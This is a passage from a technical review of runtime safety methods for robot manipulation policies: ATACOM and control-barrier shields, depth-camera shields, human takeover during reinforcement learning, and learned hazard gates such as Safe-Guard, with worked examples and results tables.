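Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, tested this with Octo, a general-purpose robot policy that they fine-tuned for air hockey. They saved versions of the policy during training and ran them in simulation with and without the ATACOM layer. No version broke the limits with the layer, but the versions broke them badly without it, even though every demonstration in the training data was safe. Success rates were similar with and without the layer. This is evidence that a shield can protect successive versions of a policy, but it is only weak evidence about exploration, because Octo learned from recordings and not by trial and error.

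On a real Franka arm, they put the same layer after π0, a VLA that had learned to pick up fruit, balls and other objects. Without the layer, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles, even in attempts that succeeded. With it, every attempt was safe by the team's criteria, and the average time for a successful attempt rose only from 23 to 25 seconds. The VLA issued commands 15 times a second, while the layer recalculated its terms 60 times a second, so the layer can shield a policy too slow to react by itself.

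The software calculated distances by covering the arm with imaginary spheres and enclosing each obstacle in a box. Tölle and colleagues drew the boxes themselves for every test to make sure they were reliable. The hardware results therefore show how the shield behaves with good information about the obstacles, but not whether a robot could gather that information unaided.

### Control barrier functions

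The collision filters that Park and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested used a more common technique, the *control barrier function*. The designer chooses a function h(x) that measures the remaining margin in state x. It is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt + a·h ≥ 0

where a is a positive constant. The margin may therefore shrink, but never faster than a times its current size. If the robot always uses its full allowance, h falls as e^(−at), which comes ever closer to zero without reaching it.

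Suppose a gripper is 10 cm from a wall and has to stay at least 2 cm away, and a is 2 per second. Then h is 8 cm, and the gripper may approach at up to 16 cm/s. The limit falls to 8 cm/s at 6 cm from the wall and to 2 cm/s at 3 cm. If the policy outputs 30 cm/s towards the wall and 10 cm/s along it when the gripper is 10 cm away, the usual filter replaces this with the nearest allowed command, 16 cm/s towards the wall and 10 cm/s along it.

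With a larger a, the filter interferes less but the arm has to brake harder. An arm moving at the allowed speed must slow at a²h, which is 32 cm/s² in this example. If a were 20, the filter would allow 160 cm/s at the same distance, and the arm would have to brake at 32 m/s², more than three times the acceleration of gravity, which few arms can do. A function h therefore counts as a control barrier function only if, in every state it has to cover, the motors can carry out at least one command that satisfies the inequality. Liu and colleagues describe finding such functions for real motors as an open problem.

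ATACOM has the same weakness. An arm 1 mm from the rail satisfies a limit on position even if it is moving towards the rail at 2 m/s and cannot stop in time. *Forward-invariant* constraints exclude such states and allow only those from which the controller can keep the robot within the limit. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared ATACOM with and without a forward-invariant constraint in a simulated air hockey task with a three-jointed arm, changing only the formula for the limit. Without the forward-invariant constraint, ATACOM violated the limits about as much as reinforcement learning with no safety method.

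Liu and colleagues also compared ATACOM with a control-barrier filter on a simulated quadrotor (a small four-rotor drone) that had to follow a target without hitting the walls. ATACOM was safer and handled random disturbances better. They attribute this partly to timing, since ATACOM starts adjusting commands as the drone nears a wall, while the barrier filter does nothing until a command fails its test. Both methods can use only the distances they are given.

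### When the camera is wrong by 3 cm

Suppose the camera in the wall example overstates distances by 3 cm. It reports 10 cm when the gripper is 7 cm from the wall. The true margin is 5 cm, so the safe speed is 10 cm/s, but the filter allows 16 cm/s.

A worse problem than the excess speed is that the filter keeps allowing motion towards the wall until the camera reports 2 cm, when the gripper would be 1 cm inside the wall. A gripper moving as fast as the filter allows touches the wall after about one second, at 2 cm/s, and then keeps pressing. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a target 1 cm inside the wall produces a force of up to 10 N. The calculated h stays above zero throughout, so the filter would log no violation.

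Changing the value of *a* affects when the contact happens but does not prevent it. The margin has to be larger than the largest distance error, plus extra room because the arm does not follow its commands exactly. A 5 cm margin would have been enough here, but it would also keep the gripper from doing anything useful within 5 cm of the wall.

When obstacles move, the robot's estimates of their speeds can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues simulated a small robot among ten obstacles that moved in circles, at up to the robot's own top speed. With exact obstacle speeds, the robot reached its target without a collision in 90% of attempts. Success fell to 64% when the software estimated the speeds from successive noisy positions, and to 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. In some failures, the robot may have arrived late rather than collided. But it did collide even with exact speeds,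 because several obstacles sometimes closed in at once and left no safe command.

### CarryOn: avoiding contact without finishing the task

A robot in a kitchen has no engineer to mark the obstacles for it, so *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield that locates them with a depth camera. The shield runs after a frozen VLA.

A vision-language model reads the instruction and identifies the object to pick up and the place to put it. Segmentation software finds both in the image, and depth readings turn the image into points in space. The gripper is allowed to touch the target, and the carried object is allowed to touch its destination, but nearly everything else counts as an obstacle. The shield then predicts how the gripper and any carried object will move over the next five actions. If it predicts that either will come within 6.67 cm of an obstacle, it releases only the actions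 before that point. If even the first action comes too close, the arm backs away and upwards for three control steps, and the shield checks again.

Wang and colleagues tested the shield on LIBERO-Safety, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The VLA was a version of π0.5 that other researchers had trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations. It still committed a violation in 52.6% of 900 attempts, compared with 71.1% for the original π0.5.

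| Policy and shield | Attempts with a violation | Successes without a violation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original π0.5 | 71.1% | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Original π0.5 with CarryOn's shield | 22.7% | 14.6% | 62.7% |
| Safety-trained π0.5 | 52.6% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Safety-trained π0.5 with VLSA | 37.7% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| Safety-trained π0.5 with CarryOn's shield | 6.1% | 25.6% | 68.3% |

The last column follows from the other two. With the safety-trained policy, CarryOn's shield removed nearly nine tenths of the violations, but clean successes barely changed. Almost all the attempts in which it prevented a violation ended as harmless failures instead. That is an improvement for anyone standing nearby, but a shield could achieve the same by stopping the robot. In fine-tuning, about three attempts in four would also end without a clean success to learn from.

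At the hardest level of one of the two groups of tasks, the safety-trained policy achieved clean successes in 29.3% of attempts with VLSA, a control-barrier filter that Wang and colleagues adapted for the comparison, and in 16.0% with CarryOn's shield. However, the violation rate was 54.0% with VLSA and 3.3% with the shield.

On a real Franka arm, the team trained a VLA to move a carrot and then put an obstacle in its way. All 20 attempts finished without contact when the shield was on, and none of 20 did when it was off. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but 20 clean attempts are still compatible with a contact rate of up to about 14%, and the policy was not learning during these tests.

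CarryOn's shield is limited by how slowly it processes camera images. Each set took 171 milliseconds on average, and a hand moving at half a metre per second covers about 8.5 cm in that time. That is more than the shield's whole threshold, most of which already allows for the robot's own motion. So the shield is much better suited to a stationary obstacle than to a person reaching across the table.

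### Retreating or holding still

When CarryOn blocks an action, it backs away instead of stopping in place. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between these two responses in simulation, using frozen OpenVLA policies.

The hazard in their study was a short circuit. A metal object that comes close to both terminals of a charged cell can bridge them, while being close to only one is not a short circuit. Their main filter therefore blocked an action if the carried object would come within 20 mm of both terminals at some point in the next three control steps. They compared four responses to a blocked action, with 192 attempts for each:

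| Response to a blocked action | Task success | Attempts with a hazard | Commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | none |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Smallest correction (barrier projection) | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| First safe option from a fixed list | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Retreating preserved nearly all of the unfiltered policy's success, while holding still lost two thirds of it and was no safer. The last column suggests that holding still does worse because the camera image hardly changes when the arm does not move, so a frozen policy is likely to propose the same blocked action again. Retreating changes the view, so the policy may propose a different action.

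The smallest correction, which resembles a control-barrier filter, left much more of the hazard. Cao and colleagues explain that it keeps the object near the boundary, where small errors are enough to cross it. That is plausible, but the comparison put this method at a disadvantage. The filter's boundary was at 20 mm, the same distance at which the study counted a hazard, so there was no room for error. Cao and colleagues chose the margins in tests with retreating. They show elsewhere that a fair comparison of blocking rules requires a separate margin for each, but they did not set separate margins for the four responses. With a wider margin, the smallest correction might have done better.

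With a 5 mm margin, hazards occurred in 8.0% of attempts under a simpler rule that blocks any approach to either terminal, and in 31.2% under the two-terminal rule. The gap disappeared with margins of 10 mm for the simpler rule and 20 mm for the two-terminal rule, where both rates fell to 1.6% and task success was nearly equal. For these tasks, the two-terminal rule's more exact description of the hazard brought almost no benefit once engineers had tuned the margins.

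Cao and colleagues also tested the filter with wrong measurements. They drew a random error for each attempt and kept it fixed throughout, as with a badly calibrated camera. Under the simpler rule, errors in the terminals' positions with a standard deviation of 20 mm raised the hazard rate from 1.6% to 9.4%. Errors in the carried object's dimensions with a standard deviation of 10 mm raised it to 12.0%. Position errors may make one terminal seem too far away and the other too close, but if the software underestimates the object's size, every clearance looks too large. A robot can therefore be less safe when it picks up an unfamiliar tool than when it is slightly wrong about the battery's position.

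### What each guarantee assumes

Only ATACOM and control barrier functions come with theorems. The results for CarryOn and the battery filter are measurements, and neither study includes a formal guarantee.

ATACOM's theorem requires equations that describe how each command changes the robot's state, and limits that vary smoothly. The robot must not reach more limits at once than it has independent commands, and the air hockey arm has seven. The motors must also be able to carry out the command that ATACOM calculates.

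The model need not be perfect. If the error in the predicted motion never exceeds ω, ATACOM brings any violation down to at most about

J ω / λ

where J is the fastest rate at which the constraint value can change with the state, and λ is the strength of the pull back to the surface. With an error of 2 cm/s, J equal to 1 and λ equal to 10 per second, the violation settles at 2 mm or less. This bound covers an arm that moves differently from the model. It does not cover a table that is 3 cm from where the software places it, because then the constraint itself is wrong.

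| Limit | Model | Sensing | Hazards covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor controller | motors and brakes work as designed | sensors inside the arm | too much motion, speed or force, wherever the arm is |
| ATACOM | known equations of motion with a bounded error; frequent control | correct positions, and the speeds of moving obstacles | smooth limits, written in advance, that the robot can satisfy together |
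| Control barrier function | known response to each command; enough braking power | distance errors smaller than the margin | whatever h measures |
| CarryOn | predicted motion over five actions | depth images and a correctly identified target | contact between the gripper or carried object and a visible obstacle |
| Battery filter | the object moves as commanded for three steps without turning | terminal positions and the size of the object | closeness to the listed terminals |

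The last column is the hardest to check, because no sensor reading shows that a hazard is missing from the list. None of the 21 air hockey limits covers a person reaching over the table. CarryOn's shield does not check whether the arm's elbow will hit something. A rule about distances can also miss a dropped object, because the gripper may open while it is a safe distance from everything. Tölle and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every constraint in advance for a robot working in open surroundings.

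## A person who can take over: HIL-SERL and later systems

A human supervisor can steer the robot away from hazards that no shield covers. Most current systems also store the supervisor's commands as training data, so the policy learns from them. A takeover can therefore protect the hardware, speed up learning, or both, and papers rarely report which.

### One practice session, step by step

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIL-SERL, which later systems often use as a starting point or a comparison. An operator first steers the arm through the task for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure. These train a classifier that supplies the reward from camera images. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and practice begins:

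1. The policy sends the arm ten commands a second while the operator watches.
2. When something looks wrong, the operator pushes a SpaceMouse, a small controller that can be moved and twisted in every direction. Its commands replace the policy's.
3. The operator steers the arm out of trouble and lets go, and the policy continues from there.
4. The software stores the policy's own steps in one buffer. It stores the operator's steps in that buffer and also in a second one, which holds the demonstrations.
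5. Meanwhile, a separate program trains the critic and the policy on batches drawn half from each buffer, and regularly sends new weights to the robot.

Storing corrections twice gives them extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps and the other buffer holds 30,000, training draws each corrected step 11 times as often as a step the policy took by itself.

The critic also learns what the corrections led to, so the policy does not have to copy them. Luo, Xu and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, an older method in which a person takes over in the same way but the policy only imitates. With the same number of practice attempts and, on most tasks, a similar number of takeovers, the imitating policies succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average, while HIL-SERL's policies succeeded in all of them.

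A correction can also hide the danger that prompted it, as the filter did in Yang and colleagues' experiments. If the operator stops the gripper 2 cm from a mug, the data contain no broken mug, and the approach to the mug looks like the start of a successful attempt. The reward does not penalize the policy for the takeover either. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn that if the operator keeps carrying attempts all the way to success, the critic overestimates its values and training can become unstable. They recommend making specific corrections and letting the robot explore in between.

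### What HIL-SERL achieved

The tasks included inserting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf, fitting a car dashboard with two arms, and flipping an object in a pan. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for nearly every task, and 6 hours for threading a timing belt over pulleys. Each trained policy succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials.

Corrections mattered much more for some tasks than for others. Without them, and with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30, the success rate was 48% for the memory card, 0% for the dashboard and 100% for the pan.

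The takeover rate, measured as the share of time steps under human control, fell to 0% by the end of training, and takeovers became shorter. Luo, Xu and colleagues plot the rate over time but do not give a total number of takeovers. In their account, a person takes over when the policy is heading for an unrecoverable or undesirable state, or when it is stuck in a habit that would take a long time to unlearn. Only the first reason concerns safety, and the plots combine the two. The motor controller protected against excessive force by limiting how hard the arm could push. The researchers do not give a count of damaged parts, but the computer that the robot assembled did start up.

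### Turning corrections into words

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed the "talk and tweak" method in *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* to learn more from each correction. Their robot had to stand a bolt upright, pick it up and fit it into a partly hidden slot. Whenever the operator corrected the arm, the software added up the movement over five steps and turned any shift of more than 1 mm into a phrase such as "move right and forward". A second network learned to adjust the policy's actions to match the phrase.

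After 101 minutes of practice, the robot succeeded in all 25 trials of each task. Without the second network, it averaged 86.7% after 128 minutes. But the test procedure allowed an operator to give verbal corrections, and Jin and colleagues do not report how often that happened, so the 100% may include human help. Success fell to 50% when the robot processed four bolts in a row, a sequence of 12 steps.

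About 15% of the practice data consisted of corrections to "unsafe or suboptimal" actions, with no breakdown between the two. The phrases describe only the direction of movement. If an operator took over because the arm was pressing too hard, the phrase would be "move up", which gives the policy no information that force was the problem.

The practice data came to about 15,000 steps at ten per second, or 25 minutes of motion. The operator was therefore in control for less than four minutes of the 101-minute session.

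### RECAP: corrections that always count as good

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used corrections on a larger scale. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method, RECAP, which trained two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robots collect a batch of attempts, the software retrains the policy on all the data so far, and the cycle may repeat.

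RECAP trains a value function to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 500 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 420. The expected number was 450, so the action has an advantage of 30. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the software labels the action "positive", and otherwise "negative". The policy learns to imitate both kinds of action, with the label as an input. When the policy runs on the robot, it is given the "positive" label so that it acts as in the positive examples.

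Human corrections skip this test and always receive the positive label. Amin and colleagues note that this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. *Q-OIL* (2026) also suggests that the assumption is weak. Eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks, and their action was better for the task than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Labeling every correction positive therefore trains the policy on the clumsy ones as well as the good ones.

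The numbers of attempts were:

| Task | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 |
| Boxes, in each of two rounds | 600 | 360 |
| T-shirts and shorts, in each of two rounds | 300 | 0 |

These are attempts that included human corrections, so they do not show the number or length of takeovers. Practice roughly halved the failure rate on mixed laundry and espresso and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. Amin and colleagues write that corrections can show the policy how to avoid catastrophic failures or recover from mistakes, and also help with exploration, so safety and learning speed are again mixed.

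The T-shirt policy improved without corrections, reaching a success rate above 90%. Another experiment, on folding a shirt with its collar facing up, is harder to interpret because the main text presents its 97% success rate as the result of learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for it.

### EXPO-FT: starting from a policy that mostly works

In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) start reinforcement learning only when the policy already succeeds in about 40% of attempts. If a pretrained VLA falls short, they first train it on demonstrations. In their eight tasks, the starting policies succeeded in 14 to 23 of 30 trials. Starting with a policy that often succeeds should mean fewer emergencies at the beginning, when HIL-SERL's operators were busiest.

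During practice, the VLA generates eight action chunks, a residual policy makes a slightly altered copy of each, and the robot runs whichever of the 16 the critic scores highest. If the operator overrides individual commands within a chunk, the software stores the chunk with only those commands replaced.

After an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data, the policies succeeded in 30 out of 30 trials on every task, though 30 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%. The tasks included scooping sweets, flipping a plastic egg and potting a pool ball. Dong and colleagues also ran HIL-SERL on four of the tasks, where it averaged 5.5 successes in 30 trials. They attribute this to starting positions that varied more than in HIL-SERL's original tests, where the variation was only a few centimetres.

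The takeover rate fell to zero. Dong and colleagues also repeated training with half as many takeovers and with none. Both versions still reached 30 out of 30 but needed substantially more practice, so in those tests human help mainly saved time. The comparison did not count collisions or dropped objects, so it does not show whether practice without a supervisor caused more of them. Dropping the egg would also have done little harm, since it was plastic.

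### How far the arm moves before a person acts

Suppose a gripper moves at 0.5 m/s, and a supervisor takes 0.7 seconds (an illustrative figure) to notice a problem, decide what to do and move the controls. The gripper travels 35 cm in that time. Delays in the machine add to this distance. If the robot receives ten commands a second, the correction may wait up to another 0.1 seconds, which adds up to 5 cm. An arm that brakes at 5 m/s² then needs a further 2.5 cm to stop.

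By the same calculation, the gripper must move no faster than 7 cm/s for a supervisor with this reaction time to protect an object 5 cm away, even if the gripper can stop instantly.

When the task requires contact, a person can stop the arm from pushing too hard only after the push has begun, even if the arm moves slowly. A memory card 1 mm above its slot and moving at 2 cm/s touches it after a twentieth of a second. If the card catches on the edge and the commanded position keeps moving for 0.7 seconds, that position ends up 14 mm past the point of contact. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the arm then presses with 14 N, unless the controller limits the force.

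As a policy improves with practice, it speeds up, which makes the supervisor's job harder. HIL-SERL's policies finished in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for policies trained by imitation. For the top panel of the shelf, the times were 2.4 and 8.9 seconds. If the paths are similar, the faster policy moves the panel almost four times as far before the supervisor can react. Amin and colleagues found corrections hard to give once their T-shirt policy approached the speed of an expert operator, so they used none.

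Some motions are, from the start, too fast for a person to correct. In one HIL-SERL task, the arm cracked a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower, and each attempt lasted at most two seconds. Luo, Xu and colleagues judged live corrections impractical and recorded 30 demonstrations instead.

Taking over can itself make the robot move suddenly. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, cites earlier work in which a mismatch at takeover made the robot's pose jump. This can happen when the controls specify a position and the operator's hand position doesn't match the robot's. A controller that specifies only movement from the current position, such as the SpaceMouse, largely avoids the problem.

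### What supervisors miss

In the *Q-OIL* experiment, people tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress. That habit is useful for teaching, but it may not prevent collisions, because a robot can be making progress on its task when it is about to hit something. The evidence is limited because the robots were simulated. Nothing could break, so the participants had little reason to watch for danger.

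Excess force is hard to see. When the arm presses slightly too hard on a memory card, the first visible sign may be the card tilting in the gripper. The operator cannot feel the contact either, because the SpaceMouse gives no force feedback. Slow slips are hard to notice because nothing looks wrong at any one moment, even though an object sliding through the gripper at 1 mm per second moves 2 cm in 20 seconds.

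Supervisors probably lose attention more often as training goes on, because they have less to do. None of the hardware studies measured these lapses or counted the hazards in which a supervisor failed to intervene. A second person could count those hazards by reviewing recordings of the training, ideally with force data alongside the video.

### Why a falling takeover rate is ambiguous

Suppose takeovers fall from 20 to 5 per 100 attempts. Two very different histories fit:

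| | Dangerous moments | Takeovers | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Later, if the policy has improved | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Later, if the supervisor has become more tolerant | 25 | 5 | 20 |

In the last row, the takeover rate has fallen by three quarters while the number of unprevented dangers has quadrupled.

The supervisor's instructions also affect the takeover rate. HIL-SERL instructs operators to intervene often at first and less as the policy improves, so some of the decline comes from the instructions themselves. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives its operator stricter rules. The operator fully controls the first three to five attempts. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets it explore within safety boundaries until time runs out, and steps in again only after five failed attempts in a row.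 The takeover rate can therefore be zero while the robot is in serious difficulty.

Tests without a supervisor's help can show whether a policy has improved at a task. HIL-SERL's 100 successful trials per task leave little doubt that its policies had improved, but they do not show that the policies had become gentler.

### Does supervision scale?

One objection is that a method that needs an attentive person for each robot cannot train thousands of robots. *UniIntervene* (2026) raises this objection to current systems, saying that they rely on frequent human corrections. The usual reply is that people are needed mainly at the beginning.

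The data support this reply for teaching. Takeovers fell to zero in both HIL-SERL and EXPO-FT, and EXPO-FT also worked without any takeovers in the tasks where Dong and colleagues tried this. RECAP neither supports nor contradicts the pattern, because its team collected the same number of box attempts with corrections in both rounds.

But the early stage of training has to be repeated for each new task, and sometimes for each new robot. HIL-SERL trains every task from scratch. When Jin and colleagues moved a policy with a 100% success rate to a second arm, its success rate fell to 0%, which they attribute mainly to differences in installation and background. Training on both arms together worked, and took 47 minutes. Longer practice without a person is only a partial solution. In their survey of self-improving robots, Luo, Bai and colleagues cite evidence that extra autonomous data often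 brings modest gains that level off, and can make a policy worse.

Software can do some of the teaching. *UniIntervene* trains a model to detect when exploration is not making progress and to steer the robot back towards situations that worked before. On real manipulation tasks, it reduced human interventions by 57% and raised the average success rate by 8.6%.

Protection is harder to share among several robots. Suppose one person supervises ten robots, each of which needs 20 seconds of help every ten minutes. The person is busy about a third of the time, so roughly one call in three has to wait. If the waiting robot is stuck, it loses a few seconds of practice. If it is about to hit something, the help comes too late. Even with a takeover rate near zero, somebody still has to be watching when an emergency happens.

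*UniIntervene++* (2026), a later version of the system, separates help with learning from safety. A learned agent provides much of the help, while a person keeps an override as an external safety layer. Its intervention rate counts the steps under human control but does not measure how many of them prevented an accident.

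## Measuring what an action gate catches and misses: Safe-Guard

The takeover studies did not count the dangers that supervisors missed. An action gate is easier to audit in simulation, because researchers can restore the moment before each decision, run the proposed action and check whether the gate was right. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for a learned gate called Safe-Guard. All of its tests used a fixed policy, so they do not show how the gate performs while a policy is learning.

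### From proposal to retreat

The policy is a *world-action model*, a network that generates both actions and video of what will follow. One part, the video expert, predicts future camera images. Another, the action expert, outputs a chunk of 16 commands, which covers about a second. In simulation, each decision works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a chunk.
2. The software holds that chunk fixed and runs the video expert again, to predict what each of three cameras would show at the end of it.
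3. Safe-Guard, a separate network with 1.7 million weights, takes in the current images, the robot's joint positions, the 16 commands and the predicted images. It outputs a risk score for each command and one for the whole chunk.
4. If all 17 scores are below a threshold, the robot runs the chunk. Otherwise it keeps its grip and moves back towards the place where the last accepted chunk began, in at most 16 small steps. The policy then proposes a new chunk from fresh images.
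5. After three rejections in a row, the robot stops.

The check adds 32 milliseconds to the 92 that the policy needs for each decision.

The second run of the video expert is worth the extra computation. The policy already predicts images while it chooses an action, but that prediction does not depend on the specific chunk under review. Shan and colleagues measured the difference in *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of safe chunks the gate lets through. Compared with using no predicted images, the policy's ordinary prediction raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points, and the prediction for the specific chunk raised it by 4.8.

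Moving the arm back before trying a new action also matters. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar gate around frozen VLAs and returns the arm to a saved position when the predicted risk is high. In simulation with one of these VLAs, the gate reduced the share of attempts with a collision, a jam or uncontrolled motion from 20.8% to 5.2%. Drawing a new action without moving the arm back reduced it only to 16.6%, because a wedged arm tends to stay wedged whatever the next command is. On three real tasks with 25 attempts each, the full system reduced hazards by about 78%. Moving the arm back cannot restore an object that has already fallen, and the policy may propose the same motion again.

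### Producing hazards on purpose

Demonstrations contain few accidents, so Shan and colleagues had to produce their own. Their software takes a moment from an expert demonstration, alters the next chunk and runs it. It might lower the hand into the table, open the gripper too early, or widen the grip slightly so that the object slips while the arm carries it. The label then depends on what physically happened, whatever the alteration was meant to cause. A chunk counts as hazardous if it leads to one of these events:

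- a contact outside an intended grasp with an impulse above 0.005 newton-seconds in one simulation step, which corresponds to an average force of 1.25 N over 4 milliseconds;
- an object dropping more than 3 cm within half a second of leaving the gripper, except in a planned release;
- a joint coming within 2 degrees of its limit or exceeding its speed limit;
- a knife reaching someone's hand, or any sharp object passing closer than 5 cm to a model animal.

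This produced 25,434 labelled examples, of which 7,392 were hazardous. A language-model agent reviewed the 6.8% of cases that the rules left ambiguous, and the team dropped the ones the agent could not settle, which were mostly gradual slips. Two people who used video to label 300 random examples agreed with the automatic labels on 95.7% of them.

*ReAP* (2026) trains a similar monitor with labels that are easier to collect, based only on whether the whole attempt succeeded. Its target risk is zero throughout a success and rises steadily to 1 during a failure. An attempt that chips a mug and still hangs it is therefore labeled as zero risk throughout. Safe-Guard's labels can record the impact, but they also count a light graze as a hazard. Shan and colleagues used the same low contact threshold when they counted hazards in the simulated trials, so a "hazardous trial" may involve only a brush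 against the table.

### Results on unseen examples

The main test used 1,352 examples, 613 hazardous and 739 safe, from scenes that none of the detectors had trained on. Safe-Guard caught 567 of the hazards and raised 60 false alarms.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard | 92.5% | 8.1% |
| Vision-language model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned | 88.3% | 9.3% |
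| ContactGuard-style monitor | 86.1% | 10.7% |
| Classifier on the policy's internal features | 78.6% | 15.3% |
| Collision check with exact geometry | 48.3% | 3.9% |
| Novelty score trained only on safe examples | 39.2% | 10.8% |

The collision check had the true shape and position of every object, which no real robot has. It still missed more than half the hazards because it flags only commands that would make the robot hit something.

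*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) describes the closest rival to Safe-Guard, a monitor with its own trained world model. Before the gripper closes, the monitor predicts a compact summary of the scene half a second after closure, and it aborts the grasp if the prediction resembles a failure. Shan and colleagues rebuilt the monitor with several changes and trained it on their own data, so the table compares the two approaches rather than the published systems.

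All these examples came from the same generator as the training data, which favours the trained detectors. On four tasks missing from Safe-Guard's training data, its balanced accuracy fell from 92.1% to 75.9%. Results for an earlier version suggest that on unfamiliar tasks the gate fails mostly by missing hazards. That version detected 84.2% of hazards in new scenes of familiar tasks and 63.2% on the unseen tasks, while the false-alarm rate implied by its balanced accuracy rose only from about 5% to 8%.

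Unfamiliar kinds of hazard cause a similar loss. When Shan and colleagues left one kind of hazard out of training at a time, Safe-Guard detected an average of 61.3% of the hazards of that kind. It did best on collisions with the table, at 78%, and worst on gradual slips, at 44%.

General-purpose AI models lose less of their accuracy on new tasks. In a sample from the four unseen tasks, GPT-6-Astra caught 43 of 57 hazards when given the labelling rules, some examples and the same predicted images as the earlier Safe-Guard, which caught 36. But GPT-6-Astra also flagged 27% of the safe examples, compared with 9% for Safe-Guard. Models of this kind took 21 to 48 seconds per answer, far too long for an arm that makes a new decision every second.

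### Why random rejection is the right comparison

Each rejection changes what the robot does next, so a good score on stored examples does not show that a gate prevents accidents. Shan and colleagues therefore ran the policy with and without Safe-Guard on four familiar tasks in new scenes, with 400 simulated trials for each. Safe-Guard reduced the share of trials with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8%. With the ContactGuard-style monitor, set to reject equally often, the share was 15.3%. On the four unseen tasks, Safe-Guard reduced the share from 29.8% to 17.3%. Task success did not fall in either set of tasks.

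These reductions alone do not prove that the gate recognises danger. A rejected chunk never runs, and the robot spends the next moments backing away slowly, so any gate that rejects chunks will prevent some accidents by luck. The useful comparison is with a gate that rejects just as many chunks but picks them at random. Shan and colleagues made it in a separate run of 160 trials per condition, in which Safe-Guard rejected 5.4% of chunks:

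| Gate | Trials with a hazard, out of 160 |
|---|---|
| None | 39 |
| Random rejection | 35 |
| ContactGuard-style monitor | 21 |
| Safe-Guard | 13 |
| Perfect detector | 5 |

Random rejection removed four hazardous trials and Safe-Guard removed 26, so nearly all of the benefit came from choosing the right chunks.

The random control is not an exact match for Safe-Guard. Three rejections in a row stop the robot, which sometimes happens with Safe-Guard but rarely with random rejections. Safe-Guard stopped the robot this way in only three trials, too few to explain a difference of 22. The unseen tasks had no random control, so the best comparison there is the ContactGuard-style monitor, which left a hazard in 21.0% of trials at the same rejection rate.

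### Contacts and dropped objects

In another 400-trial run, which used the earlier version of Safe-Guard, Shan and colleagues sorted the hazardous trials by their first event. "Loss of support" covers objects that slip, fall or tip over. Each gate in the table rejected about 7% of chunks.

| Gate | Contact | Loss of support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 56 | 108 |
| Geometric check | 11 | 49 | 60 |
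| ContactGuard-style monitor | 22 | 40 | 62 |
| Safe-Guard without predicted images | 22 | 43 | 65 |
| Safe-Guard | 14 | 25 | 39 |
| Geometric check or Safe-Guard | 9 | 27 | 36 |

The geometric check, which again had exact shapes and positions, was slightly better than Safe-Guard at preventing contacts. It did little to prevent dropped objects, because the positions of the arm and the object do not determine whether a grip will hold. A control barrier function that measures only distances would have the same limitation. The predicted images helped most with dropped objects, reducing them from 43 to 25.

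Combining the two gates brought almost no further gain, partly because the team raised Safe-Guard's threshold to keep the number of rejections the same. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the roles more strictly. A geometric shield decides which actions are allowed, and learned risk scores only rank those actions, so a mistake by the learned model can't let a forbidden action through. This protects the geometric limits but leaves only the ranking to guard against slips and drops. The paper's main safety statistic is the share of collisions that the system fails to predict. It reports that this share fell from 0.21 to 0.14 in simulation "at matched recall", which is hard to interpret because the share is normally one minus the recall.

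Shan and colleagues also traced the causes of the 39 hazardous trials that still occurred with Safe-Guard. In 22 of them, the gate had accepted a chunk that directly caused the hazard. In another 12, a chunk accepted earlier led to a hazard that would have happened even if the robot had then held still. For example, a block released off-centre may topple more than a second later. Two hazards began during a retreat or a stop, and three remained unexplained.

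The group of 12 limits what better detection can achieve. A gate that predicts one second ahead can detect every hazard within that second and still allow accidents that take longer to develop. For the same reason, the perfect detector in the 160-trial run left five hazardous trials.

### Why most alarms are false

Nearly half of the 1,352 test examples were hazardous, but in normal operation hazards are much rarer. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 chunks are hazardous and the gate has the rates from that test:

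10 × 0.925 ≈ 9 hazards caught

990 × 0.081 ≈ 80 false alarms

About nine in ten alarms are then false.

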